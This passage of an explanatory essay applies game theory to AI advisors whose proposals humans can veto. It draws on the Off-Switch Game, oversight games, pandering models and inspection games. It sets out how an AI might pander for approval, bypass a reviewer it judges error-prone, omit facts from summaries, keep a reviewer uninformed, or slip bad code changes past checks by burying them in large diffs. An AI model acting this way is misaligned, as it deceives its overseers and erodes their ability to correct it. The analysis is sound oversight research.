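The agent panders towards the rewrite even though its average value is 4 and the patch's is 5. An honest "rewrite" means that the rewrite is worth 7, while an honest "patch" means only that the rewrite is a dud, and leaves open whether the patch is good. Che and colleagues call the rewrite "conditionally better-looking", meaning that it has the higher expected value once the reviewer learns that an honest advisor ranked it first. To predict which way an advisor will pander, a designer therefore has to compare how good each option is when an honest advisor would rank it first, rather than how good it is on average.

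The manager also approves some patches only because of this distortion. If the agent ranked the changes honestly, she would reject every patch, including those worth 6. By passing over some of the weak patches, the agent raises the average value of those it does propose enough that she approves a few. In the hiring case, the dean might never accept a candidate from a lesser-known university if the department proposed one whenever he was marginally the best. If the department proposes him only when he is far better than his rivals, the dean sometimes agrees, so the candidate benefits from the department's bias against him.

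Even the agent would not gain from a binding promise to rank honestly. It scores 4.125 on average in equilibrium, but would score 3.5 under such a promise because the manager would approve no patches. The agent would also do slightly worse with a manager who believed its rankings were already honest than with one who knew that it panders. The trusting manager would approve every rewrite and no patches, so the agent would propose only rewrites and score 4.

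The pattern is smoother when values vary continuously. Che and colleagues work out a case with exponentially distributed values, where small values are common and large ones rare. Suppose the better-looking option averages 1.5, the other averages 1 and the default is worth 1.7. By their formulas, the reviewer approves the weaker-looking option 64% of the time, and the advisor recommends it only when it is worth at least 1.56 times as much as its rival. If the better-looking option's average rises to 2, the approval rate for the weaker-looking option rises to 86%, because beating a stronger rival is better evidence of quality.

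For the same reason, an advisor can persuade with two options where it would fail with one. At b₀ = 5.25, the manager would reject either the patch (average 5) or the rewrite (average 4) if it were the only option. When both are available, the agent can compare them, and she learns something from the comparison. Che and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the advisor never gains by hiding an available option.

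Extra information can also hurt the reviewer. If she learns only how the options compare with each other, and not how either compares with the default, one option looks better to her, which encourages the advisor to pander. Che and colleagues conclude that she would rather not have this information unless she can commit to ignoring it.

### Advisors that care only about approval

The coding agent still scores more for getting a rewrite worth 7 approved than for one worth 1. The salesperson in Chung and Harbaugh's *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts* earns the same commission on either of two products and nothing if the customer buys neither. One product suits the customer and the other is worthless to her, and only the salesperson knows which. The customer also has an alternative of her own, and the salesperson doesn't know how good it is.

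Suppose product A is worth 1 to the customer when it suits her, and product B is worth 0.8 when it suits her. If the salesperson were honest, she would accept A more often, so he has a reason to recommend A even when B suits her. In equilibrium, he recommends A in a quarter of the cases where B suits her. That lowers the expected value of a recommended A from 1 to 0.8, so she accepts both recommendations equally often and he has nothing more to gain by lying.

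Approval rates are therefore an unreliable sign of pandering. The coding agent's manager always approves the favoured option and approves the other a quarter of the time, whereas this customer accepts both products at the same rate. The two cases differ in whether the advisor gives up any quality of its own when it panders.

Chung and Harbaugh tested their predictions in a laboratory. When the decision maker already leaned towards one action, experts recommended it significantly more often, though they earned the same from either action, and decision makers discounted the recommendation. As in other experiments of this kind, most participants were somewhat reluctant to lie, so the results support the predicted direction of pandering better than its predicted size. In another treatment, decision makers didn't know whether the expert earned more from one action. Unbiased experts then tended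 to recommend the opposite action to avoid suspicion, and decision makers didn't seem to allow for this enough. A reviewer is better off knowing how her advisor earns its reward, even if the reward stays the same.

### A second bias can offset the first

An advisor's private preference for one option might cancel its tendency to pander towards a better-looking one. *An example of conflicts of interest as pandering disincentives* (Chiba and Leong, 2015) shows that this can happen when the reviewer chooses freely. *Countervailing Conflicts of Interest in Delegation Games* (Chiba and Leong, 2023) extends the analysis to vetoes.

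In their illustration, a city asks an outside consultant whether to build a bridge or a pool. Only one will succeed, and the consultant's evidence points to the right one with a known probability, say 70%. A successful bridge is worth 1 to the city and a successful pool 0.6. The city pays the construction cost, which nobody knows until the consultant has reported. It builds if the expected benefit exceeds the cost, and in the model this makes the chance of approval proportional to the expected benefit. The consultant pays nothing and gains only if a project goes ahead and succeeds.

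If the consultant is honest, a recommended bridge is worth 0.7 to the city and a recommended pool is worth 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The city's chance of approving each project is proportional to these values, so it is more likely to approve the bridge. Suppose the consultant values success exactly as the city does, and the evidence points to the pool. A pool that goes ahead is then worth 0.42 to the consultant, and a bridge only 0.3. Multiplying these by the relative chances of approval gives 0.42 × 0.42 = 0.176 for the pool and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the bridge. The consultant therefore does better by recommending the bridge, so honesty isn't stable. In equilibrium, the consultant recommends the bridge in about 39% of the cases where the evidence favours the pool.

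A consultant who values a successful pool at 1 gets 0.42 × 0.7 = 0.294 from recommending it, which is more than 0.21, so the consultant reports truthfully. Consultants also report truthfully at any value from 0.71 to 3.89, and the city's expected benefit is about 13% higher with one of these biased consultants than with the unbiased one. Above 3.89, the consultant sometimes recommends a pool when the evidence is against it, and above about 5.4, the consultant always recommends a pool.

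A veto can also beat free choice here. Suppose a successful pool is worth only 0.3 to the city. An honestly recommended pool is then worth 0.21, while a bridge is worth 0.3 even with the evidence against it. With free choice, the city would respond to a pool recommendation by considering only the bridge, so the consultant has no reason to report anything useful. A veto prevents the city from switching to the bridge. If the consultant values a successful pool at, say, 2, its reports are truthful and the city does about 7% better than under free choice.

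This remedy depends on the city's uncertain costs. An honestly recommended pool gets built whenever costs turn out low, and the consultant likes pools enough to take that chance. In the software example, b₀ is known, and the manager would reject every honestly recommended patch. Doubling the value the agent puts on patches would only lower their approval rate from a quarter to an eighth, and she would still expect 5.7. Few designers could set a bias precisely enough to rely on this effect, so it is more useful as a warning that removing an advisor's bias towards an unpopular option can make its reports worse.

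### Vetoing at random

The manager in the example decides after hearing the recommendation, and by then she does what looks best. She could do better by fixing her approval rates in advance. Suppose she binds herself to approve every rewrite and a quarter of the patches, exactly as in equilibrium. The agent is still indifferent when the values are 1 and 4, but it no longer has to pander to keep patches acceptable to her, so it can simply tell the truth. She then expects 4.125 + 0.375b₀, or about 6.09 when b₀ is 5.25, which is better than full delegation. (Che and colleagues give the payoff as 6.6, but that is the value of b₀ at which the scheme becomes no better than always taking the default.)

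She can also make honesty strictly better for the agent while giving up very little. If she approves 30% of patches, a patch worth 4 scores 1.2 on average, compared with 1 for the rewrite, and her expected value still rounds to 6.09.

Hu and Lei apply random vetoes to a more extreme advisor, one that prefers an aggressive policy to a mild one whatever the facts are. This political advisor knows which policy fits the conditions, and each is equally likely to fit. The policymaker gains 1 from the policy that fits and loses 3 from the one that doesn't. The advisor gets 2 from the aggressive policy and 1 from the mild one. Both get 0 from the status quo. Without useful advice, either policy would bring the policymaker (1 − 3)/2 = −1 on average, so he keeps the status quo.

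If the policymaker commits to approving every mild proposal and vetoing half of the aggressive ones, the advisor expects 1 from proposing the mild policy and ½ × 2 = 1 from proposing the aggressive one. It gains nothing from lying, so it may as well propose the policy that fits. The policymaker then gets 1 when conditions call for the mild policy and ½ on average when they call for the aggressive one, or ¾ overall. He would get 1 with full information, so the vetoes lose him a quarter of what the advice could be worth.

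In a 2022 working paper, Hu and Lei find the same pattern when proposals can be more or less bold. Under the best scheme, the reviewer approves modest proposals outright and vetoes the rest more often the bolder they are. The advisor proposes something slightly less bold than the reviewer would ideally want, which barely hurts the reviewer and lets her veto less often.

The commitment is hard for the reviewer to keep. When the advisor is honest, the policymaker knows that every aggressive proposal is right, but he still has to reject half of them. If he gives in and approves them all, the advisor will propose nothing else, and he is back to doing nothing. The manager is instead tempted to reject too often, because she has to approve some patches that she expects to be worth less than the other work. Neither can decide case by case. A system that picks the outcome at random before anyone reads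 the proposal would be more credible, but the organisation would have to defend rejecting a good proposal because of a random draw, which would be hard to do for a medical treatment.

The reviewer also has to know the advisor's payoffs. If the advisor valued the aggressive policy at 3 instead of 2, a veto rate of one half would no longer be enough. The advisor would always propose the aggressive policy, and the policymaker, committed to approving half of those proposals, would lose ½ on average. The veto rate would need to be two thirds. Even at the right rate, this advisor is indifferent between telling the truth and lying, so it may still lie. The manager can avoid that problem by approving patches slightly more often, because her agent cares which change is better.

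Che and colleagues suggest a less awkward way to commit, by handing the decision to someone who values the default less than the reviewer does. When values vary continuously, a well-chosen deputy does as well as the best random scheme, though some pandering remains. For example, a company could let a team leader approve the agent's proposals if the leader values the team's other work, but less than the manager does.

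### Which AI systems are in this position

An AI advisor resembles the coding agent if its training reward or its vendor's fee depends on approval, a rejected recommendation earns no credit for what happens next, and the reviewer can't easily judge the recommendation herself.

Cursor, a code editor, comes close on the first two counts. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept it with a keystroke. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how the company trains the model on these decisions with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more common. In a simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. A suggestion with a probability p of acceptance therefore has an expected reward of p − 0.25. Suppose programmers accept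 a familiar edit 60% of the time and a better but stranger one 40% of the time. A model trained on this reward alone would learn to show the familiar edit. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size.

Unlike the agent in the example, Tab can stay silent, and it does better to do so when a suggestion has less than a 25% chance of acceptance. It could therefore distort its advice by leaving out unusual but valuable suggestions. The company's coding agent once similarly learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. The company wanted this result, which may mean only that the model shows fewer bad suggestions, but pandering would also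 raise the acceptance rate.

Tab fits the third condition less well because a programmer can read a two-line suggestion before accepting it. Che and colleagues note that the problem they study disappears if the reviewer sees exactly what the recommended option is worth. The incentive matters more when a programmer approves a thousand-line change based on a summary.

Chatbots trained on human comparisons also seek approval, but the rater usually has to pick one of two answers and has no default to fall back on. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models this case. One chatbot knows the answer, the other is guessing, and each wants only to be chosen. The rater has a rough idea of the truth and can rule out answers that don't fit it. If she tossed a coin whenever both answers were plausible, the guesser would do best with a moderate answer, which is more likely to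 fit whatever she knows. In the equilibrium that is best for her, she favours the more extreme answer in such cases just enough to remove that advantage, and the informed chatbot tells the truth.

Competition may not help when advisors promote different projects. Che and colleagues expect it to worsen pandering in that case, because each rival's proposal acts as a more attractive default. Hörner and Onuchic's result also depends on the rater having some knowledge of her own and breaking ties in a particular way that real raters may not follow.

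This analysis does not apply to systems that learn from outcomes. Pulse 2.0's *Cursor* describes training tasks in which a model restores deleted features of a program and is rewarded according to the program's tests. Reviewers' opinions don't affect that reward, so it gives the model no reason to pander to them, although the model may still find ways to cheat the tests. The analysis also would not apply to a deployed advisor whose score included the value of the default after a rejection. The coding agent would then gain 5.25 from a rejection, as the manager does, and when the values were 1 and 4 it would tell her to reject both changes.

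## When the advisor shares the reviewer's aims but not the same information

If a coding agent's score counts the value of the default, its aims match its manager's exactly, so it has no reason to pander to her. Her veto can still affect what it tells her if it expects her to reject good proposals by mistake, or if she doubts that it shares her aims.

### Whether an aligned AI accepts review

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) provides the basic model. An AI is considering an action worth U to a human, where U may be negative. The AI can act without asking, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or vetoes it by switching the AI off, which is worth 0. The AI wants to maximize U but is unsure of its value. The human knows U when she sees the proposal, although she couldn't have written her preferences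 down beforehand.

A human who never errs allows the action exactly when U is positive, so waiting yields E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for the average over everything the AI thinks possible. Without her, the AI can only act or stop on the basis of the average U, which yields max(E[U], 0). The gain from waiting is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the AI thinks that U could be above or below zero.

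Suppose the coding agent wants to clear out an old database. It gives a probability of 0.6 that this is worth +10 to the team, and 0.4 that it is worth −10 because someone still needs the records. Acting at once yields 6 − 4 = 2. Deferring to a manager who always judges correctly yields 6, because she stops the harmful deletions. If she errs with probability ε in either direction, deferring yields

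0.6 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.4 × ε × 10 = 6 − 10ε.

The agent should defer only if ε is at most 0.4, which is also its own chance of being wrong if it acts. Whenever the possible gain and loss are equal, an aligned AI that leans towards acting will defer only to someone who errs no more often than it thinks it would. An agent that is 95% sure won't wait for a manager who is wrong one time in ten. If it is completely sure, any chance of a mistaken rejection is a reason to bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't let the toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off.

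This makes overconfidence dangerous even in a well-meaning AI. If the AI is 95% sure when the evidence supports only 60%, it will bypass a manager who errs 20% of the time, and the team will get 2 on average instead of 4. Designers could make the AI less sure of itself, but in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an AI with more uncertainty than the evidence warranted produced less value, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. In their model, the human is the AI's only source of information about U. They note that an AI with other sources might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide.

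An aligned AI has a motive to evade a manager who rejects too many good actions, but not one who approves everything, whatever the cause of the errors. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives the value of deferring when the human errs at different rates on good and bad actions. If the manager rejects a share r of good deletions and approves a share a of harmful ones, deferring is worth 6(1 − r) − 4a to the AI. Deferring to a manager who approves everything is worth 2, the same as acting alone, so the AI has no reason to avoid her. Deferring to a manager who catches every harmful deletion is worth less than 2 if she also rejects more than two thirds of the good ones.

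The bank's AI cannot bypass the loan officer, but it writes the summary page she reads. If it expects her to reject sound applicants because she tends to misread an old missed payment, leaving the payment out has the same effect as bypassing her on that point. An AI that shares the bank's aims could therefore omit facts, and it would be most likely to do so when it was most confident in its own judgement.

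### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the Off-Switch Game, the human knows everything that matters, but someone reviewing an AI's work rarely does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. Both still want the same outcome, and the human still reasons perfectly.

In the main example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the AI doesn't. The AI knows whether the code was written for version 1.0 (legacy) or version 2.0 (modern), but she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0 to both of them, and running it is worth the following:

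| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for permission, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. The two of them get 1 on average.

They do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits for approval only when the code is modern. The user still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The AI now bypasses a perfectly rational user half the time, and she benefits. Its mistakes with legacy code do little harm, and because it never asks about legacy code, she knows that any code it does ask about is modern.

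Part of the original result still holds. Garber and colleagues prove that if the human knows everything the AI knows, always deferring is as good as any other policy, even if neither of them knows the full situation. The same is true if the AI can tell the human everything it has seen. In the file example, it only needs to add one word ("legacy" or "modern"). The AI can then always ask, the user can always decide correctly, and the average rises to 2. An aligned AI has no reason to lie in that message, because the user will act on it as the AI would want. If instead the AI knows everything the human knows, it never needs to ask.

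Between these extremes, extra information never lowers what the two can achieve together, but it doesn't always increase deference. Garber and colleagues show this with a second version of the game, which has three equally likely systems and two types of code.

| User's system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the AI to ask every time and for her to approve only if the version is 2.0, which yields an average payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, she can tell 1.0 from 1.1, and the best plan is for the AI to run code A without asking and consult her only about code B, which she rejects if the version is 1.0. The average payoff rises to 4/3, but the AI asks half as often even though the user is better informed.

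Letting the AI send more messages can also make it defer less. For a channel of any size, Garber and colleagues construct a game in which giving the AI one more possible message changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring. In other examples, the AI defers less when it knows less or when the human can tell it less. They leave open how often such cases arise in practice. The drop in deference does no harm if the payoff in the model captures everything the human cares about. It would matter to a bank that wanted a person to consider every refusal for reasons left out of the AI's objective.

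All of this assumes that the reviewer works out what the AI's decision to ask her implies. Garber and colleagues also consider a reviewer who judges each request as if the case had been picked at random. Giving this reviewer more information can make both her and the AI worse off. For example, an extra fact might lead her to approve an action that is good on average but bad in the cases the AI brings to her. An AI that could choose what she sees might therefore prefer to show her less, even though it wants only what is best for her.

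### When a request for review carries no weight

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies this choice over many steps. At each step, a fixed, already trained system proposes an action, and an AI layer on top chooses between "play", which carries out the action, and "ask". The human simultaneously chooses between "trust" and "oversee". She can change or stop the action only if the AI asks and she oversees, so the AI decides whether she has a veto.

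The paper's main theorem states that if the AI gains by acting on its own instead of asking the human in some situation, the human doesn't lose by it. The theorem has two conditions. First, when either side alone changes its behaviour, its payoff must change by the same amount as a single quantity that both sides share. Second, the human's payoff minus that quantity must not fall when the AI stops asking. If the AI and the human have identical payoffs, as in the paper's experiments, the theorem follows immediately.

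The guarantee weakens quickly when payoffs differ. If each side's reward can differ from a common one by up to κ per step, the human may lose as much as 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight each side puts on the next step relative to the present one. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.1, the loss could be up to 40, compared with a reward of 10 for reaching the goal in the paper's first experiment.

Overman and Bayati also bound how far oversight can reduce performance on the original task. Their bound assumes that the human replaces a bad action with one nearly as good as the system would normally achieve. If she can only shut the system down, the bound holds only when shutting down is nearly as good as carrying on.

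The first experiment is a small grid in which lava has appeared on the system's usual route. The simulated human can recognise lava but doesn't know the way to the goal, so she corrects the system by picking a safe move at random. After 2,500 rounds of training, the pair no longer entered the lava, and each side eventually intervened on about 28% of steps, down from about half. The second experiment uses 144 office-style tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. Two language models, one playing the human, learned to ask and oversee at the risky steps. The paper includes no test with real people. Because an "ask" contains no explanation, the results concern when an AI requests review, not how accurately it would describe a problem.

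*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives both sides private information in a simpler setting where the environment doesn't change. A warehouse robot is about to pull an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way, which the operator can't see from the floor. The retrieval is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, and she puts the chance of a faulty shelf at 30%. Its expected value to her is therefore 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would allow it.

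Suppose the operator treats a request for review as routine. She would intervene only if she thought the chance of a fault was above 430/1,270, or about 34%. The robot expects her not to intervene, and asking would lose time worth 100, so it doesn't ask. It carries out the retrieval and the stack falls. The robot shares the operator's aims and knows about the danger, but reporting it is pointless because she ignores requests.

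If the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a fault, the operator can infer from a request that the retrieval is harmful, and she stops it. The robot is still unsure about her preferences, because some operators would want the item even at the risk of a collapse. Tong shows that asking is worthwhile if the chance that she would want to stop is above 100/840, or about 12%. In the example, that chance is 50%, and agreeing on what a request means is worth 96 per retrieval on average. The 12% threshold doesn't depend on how common faults are, because the robot asks only after finding one.

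The accident also depends on the interface, since Tong's robot can only proceed or ask. A robot that could drop its own proposal, as the AI in the Off-Switch Game can, might avoid the accident without her help. But the rule for requests applies more widely. If an AI asks for approval of everything, the reviewer learns nothing about a particular case from the request and has to rely on her general impression of the system.

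Repetition can solve the problem in two ways. The operator may learn quickly from accidents, because nine in ten retrievals from a faulty shelf end with a dropped item or a fallen stack, and retrievals from a sound shelf never do. Or the robot can ask even though she will ignore the request this time, so that she takes the next one seriously. Tong proves that asking every time beats never asking if the chance that she would want to stop is slightly above the 12% threshold. The margin is needed because the benefit arrives one round late. He doesn't work out the best policy overall.

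### What the advisor learns from being overruled

A rejection is an obstacle for the AI, but it is also evidence that the proposed action is harmful. Before asking, the coding agent thinks there is a 40% chance that the deletion is harmful. If the manager errs 10% of the time and says no, that chance rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.06), or 86%. If she errs 40% of the time, it rises only to 50%, where the agent is indifferent between acting and stopping. If she errs more often than that, the agent would still favour the deletion after she refused it. This also explains why deference stops benefiting the agent at ε = 0.4.

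In Tong's model, the robot sees what happens after a retrieval but not how much the operator minds, so it learns her preferences mainly from her interventions. As long as she approves every request, its estimate of what she wants doesn't change. When she stops a retrieval, the robot learns something about her, but nobody sees how the retrieval would have turned out, so neither of them gets new evidence about the shelf. A company that retrains its AI on reviewers' decisions will have the same gap in its data, because rejected proposals have no outcomes.

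### When the reviewer doubts the advisor's motives

So far the reviewer has known that the AI shares her aims, but a loan officer usually can't know this. Even if the vendor switched to a flat fee and removed the AI's bias, she might still suspect it of pushing large loans.

*Strategic Communication Under Perceived Misalignment of Interests* (Ballyk, 2025) turns this into a game with a veto. Three pots stand in a row, each with a sprinkler above it, and one contains a seed. The seed has a 45% chance of being in pot 1, 35% in pot 2 and 20% in pot 3. Sprinkler 1 is the default, and the reviewer can only accept or reject a recommendation to switch. She earns $16 if the chosen sprinkler is above the seed, $13 if it is one place away and $10 if it is two places away. One time in three, the recommendation comes from an advisor who knows where the seed is and earns the same as she does. Otherwise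 it comes from a computer that always recommends sprinkler 3.

Suppose honest advisors always name the right sprinkler and the reviewer is told "3". Accepting gains her $6 if the seed is in pot 3 and loses her $6 if it is in pot 1. Every advisor recommends sprinkler 3 when the seed is in pot 3, which has a probability of 0.20. Only the computer recommends it when the seed is in pot 1, and the probability that the seed is there and the computer is advising is 0.45 × ⅔ = 0.30. She should therefore reject the recommendation. An honest advisor who foresees this will recommend sprinkler 2 when the seed is in pot 3, because the $13 it yields is better for both of them than the $10 from a rejection. The reviewer accepts, but she can no longer tell whether the seed is in pot 2 or pot 3.

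The game's probabilities and payments give the reviewer's average earnings under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Reviewer's average earnings |
|---|---|
| She has to follow every recommendation | $13.50 |
| She always keeps the default | $13.75 |
| Veto, honest advisors name the right sprinkler | $14.10 |
| Veto, honest advisors shade "3" to "2" | $14.30 |
| Veto, and she knows who is advising | $14.50 |

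The veto makes the honest advisor's report less accurate, but the reviewer is still better off than she would be without the veto. Her distrust is reasonable here, since two thirds of the recommendations come from the computer. If enough recommendations came from honest advisors, she could accept all of them and the honest advisors could tell the truth. Ballyk's condition for this is q₃ ≥ q₁(1 − p), where q₁ and q₃ are the chances that the seed is in pot 1 and pot 3, and p is the chance that the advisor is honest. With these pots, p has to be at least 56%.

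In the main experiment, 67 students played honest advisors and 68 played reviewers for 20 rounds. About 70% of reviewers accepted "2" and rejected "3" in an average round. Most advisors didn't adapt by shading their recommendations. In the first round, 21% shaded and 63% told the truth. By the last round, 45% were shading, even though advisors had seen after every round how a reviewer would have responded. In an extra round, advisors could choose a separate plan for each way the reviewer might behave, and 78% chose to shade for a reviewer who would reject "3".

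Ballyk concludes that the advisors hadn't been thinking about the reviewer's response, and that a preference for honesty doesn't explain their candour. A second experiment supports this. When advisors had to predict reviewers' behaviour before some of the rounds, the share who shaded was between 36% and 84% higher than in the same rounds of the main experiment. Even an AI whose only aim is to help the reviewer might likewise become less candid once a prompt describes her habits, or once training on her past decisions lets it predict how she will respond.

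In Ballyk's game, shading improves the current decision. *Political Correctness* (Morris 2001) instead describes an honest advisor who makes the current decision worse so that people will listen to her later. The title refers to statements people avoid because of what listeners would infer about the speaker.

One of his examples is an investor deciding how much to put into a risky asset. The asset is equally likely to do well or badly, and an advisor has evidence that is usually right. A good advisor wants what the investor wants, while a bad one wants to sell as much of the asset as possible. After deciding, the investor sees how the asset performed and revises his opinion of the advisor, and then they face a second, similar decision. The investor can choose any amount, so this is free choice, but the advisor's incentive would be similar under a veto if the investor were more likely to reject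 advice from someone he distrusted.

Suppose half of advisors are good, and advisors' evidence is right 90% of the time. Good advisors report it truthfully, while bad ones always say "buy". If an advisor says "buy" and the asset does badly, the chance that she is good falls from 50% to 9%. If the asset does well, it still falls, to 47%, because bad advisors say "buy" more often than good ones. Only saying "don't buy" improves her reputation. A good advisor who cares about the second decision therefore has a reason to say "don't buy" even when her evidence favours buying.

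The more often good advisors avoid recommending "buy", the more suspicious that recommendation becomes, until bad advisors avoid it too. Morris proves that if the second decision matters enough to the good advisor, her first recommendation conveys no information. This holds even if she cares about her reputation only because she wants her later advice to influence decisions. An AI that cared about a bank's future loans would want the same, as would a vendor hoping to renew its contract.

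Keeping track of an advisor's record also gives bad advisors a reason to exaggerate less and helps the decision maker learn what kind of advisor he has. Morris shows that either benefit may or may not outweigh the loss of candour, depending on the circumstances. When the loss is larger, the decision maker would do better to commit to ignoring what the first recommendation suggests about the advisor's motives. The unbiased experts in the one-round experiment by Chung and Harbaugh had a more immediate reason to avoid suspicion, because a suspicious decision maker was more likely to reject both options.

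## When the threat to override is believable

A veto affects an advisor's reports only if the advisor expects the reviewer to use it. In most of the models so far, the reviewer needs no time or effort to work out what each recommendation implies, so the AI can expect her to reject whatever she ought to reject. A real loan officer may approve a recommendation because finding out more would take an hour. If the AI learns this in training, her veto stops influencing what it reports.

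### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on who has information. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out what several possible projects are worth. Some projects would be disastrous, so a superior who has learned nothing won't pick one herself. If the subordinate proposes his favourite, she approves it, because on average it is better for her than doing nothing. He then has real authority, even though she has the right to decide. If she does learn what the projects are worth, she picks her own favourite, so her formal authority lets her choose freely rather than just veto his proposal.

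Overloading a superior shifts real authority to her subordinates. When she has more people to supervise, she learns less about each one's projects and approves more projects she would otherwise have rejected. Urgency has the same effect. When a product will soon be obsolete, each week of checking uses up part of its useful life, so she stops checking sooner and approves it. A subordinate with a project she would dislike might therefore propose it late, although the delay could make her suspicious. A coding agent that asks for approval an hour before a release has the same advantage, even if no one intended it.

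*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers still give the final approval. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) lists what a person needs for their approval to be meaningful: access to the evidence and any objections, the ability to request more checks, and genuine power to override or escalate.

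Checking more can leave a superior worse off, because a subordinate who may be overruled has less reason to investigate, as does a committee whose bills the House can amend. Suppose the superior's best project is worth 1 to her and the subordinate's favourite is worth 0.6. Let E be the probability that she informs herself, and suppose his effort gives him a probability 1 − E of finding his favourite. She then gets E + 0.6(1 − E)² on average, which is 0.6 if she never informs herself but only 0.583 if she does so one time in six. She has to inform herself more than one time in three to do better than if she never checked, even ignoring the time it takes. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a company should give its managers more subordinates than they can comfortably supervise, because an overloaded manager can't interfere much and her subordinates know it.

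They contrast this with models of monitoring, where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong, such as cheating on taxes. In those models, more checking makes people behave better. A manager who searches a coding agent's work for leaked passwords or deleted tests is monitoring it. If she instead keeps replacing its sound designs with her own, the agent has less reason to investigate, at least if its training or a computing budget makes it save effort.

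The model also gives the subordinate a reason to keep his superior uninformed. Suppose he can give her material that makes checking easier. If she informs herself, she picks her own favourite, which gives him a share β of what his favourite would. If she doesn't, he gets his favourite with probability e, the chance that he has found it. So he helps her only if β is greater than e. An AI that has read the whole file has an e close to 1, so by this rule it would rather keep the loan officer uninformed unless their aims are almost the same. It would not have this reason if the officer fully delegated the decision to it.

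### An inspection example

The following example uses made-up numbers to show how the amount a manager loses by checking an agent's work affects the agent's honesty. A coding agent writes changes to a program and knows which 30% are bad. It submits every good change, and it can drop a bad one or submit it as good. Its manager gains 6 from approving a good change and loses 10 from approving a bad one. Before deciding, she can check a change, which lowers her payoff by 1 and always reveals whether the change is bad. The agent's score rises by 1 when she approves a bad change, falls by 4 when she catches one, and stays the same when the agent drops one.

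Neither side can do the same thing every time. If the agent never submitted bad changes, checking would be a waste and the manager would stop. The agent would then submit all of its bad changes, and she would start checking again. In equilibrium, the agent submits bad changes just often enough that the manager is indifferent between checking and not checking, and she checks just often enough that the agent is indifferent between submitting a bad change and withholding it.

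A check saves the manager 10 if the change is bad, so it is worth its cost of 1 when at least one submission in ten is bad. If the agent submits a share m of its bad changes, the bad share of all submissions is

0.3m / (0.7 + 0.3m).

Setting this equal to 0.1 gives m = 0.07/0.27, or about 26%. If the manager checks a share c of submissions, the agent scores an average of (1 − c) − 4c = 1 − 5c for a bad one, which is zero when c is 20%.

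Out of 1,000 changes, 300 are bad. The agent drops 222 of these and submits 78, and the manager catches 16 of those 78. Most of the benefit of her veto therefore comes from bad changes the agent never submits. She averages 3.42 per change, compared with 1.2 if she approved everything and the agent submitted everything.

If the agent's penalty rises from 4 to 9, a bad submission scores 1 − 10c, so checking falls to 10%. The misreporting rate m stays the same because it depends only on the manager's payoffs. With fewer checks, more bad changes get through. The manager is no worse off, because what she saves on checks offsets the extra damage to her, but anyone else harmed by bad changes is worse off.

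If the cost of a check doubles to 2, she checks only when at least a fifth of submissions are bad. The agent then submits a share m = 0.14/0.24, or 58%, of the bad changes. If the cost is above 3, she never checks, because even when the agent submits every bad change, only 30% of submissions are bad and a check saves 3 on average. She still approves everything, because her average payoff from doing so is positive (0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 10 = 1.2).

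| Situation | Bad changes the agent submits | Submissions the manager checks | Bad changes approved per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 26% | 20% | 62 |
| Penalty of 9 instead of 4 | 26% | 10% | 70 |
| Check costs 2 instead of 1 | 58% | 20% | 140 |
| Check costs more than 3 | 100% | 0% | 300 |
| Manager gets a bonus of 10 per catch | 12% | 20% | 29 |
| Only 12% of changes are bad | 81% | 20% | 78 |

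The agent gains a lot if it can raise the effort of checking its work above 3, for instance by hiding a bad change in a thousand lines of good ones. A slight increase in effort doesn't help the agent, since a bad change still scores zero on average.

The last row of the table describes a better agent, which makes fewer bad changes but gets more of them approved. The manager checks only if at least a tenth of submissions are bad, so an agent that makes fewer bad changes can submit a larger share of them. If less than 10% of the agent's changes are bad, she never checks. Only when about 6% or less are bad do fewer bad changes get through than when 30% are. The manager still prefers the better agent because it produces more good changes.

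This model assumes that checks catch every bad change. If they caught only half, the manager would have to check 40% of submissions and the agent would submit 58% of its bad changes. The model also assumes that the agent never makes an honest mistake, but a real penalty would also fall on errors the agent didn't know about. Finally, it assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs and habits, but a deployed agent may not adjust to a busier manager until someone retrains it.

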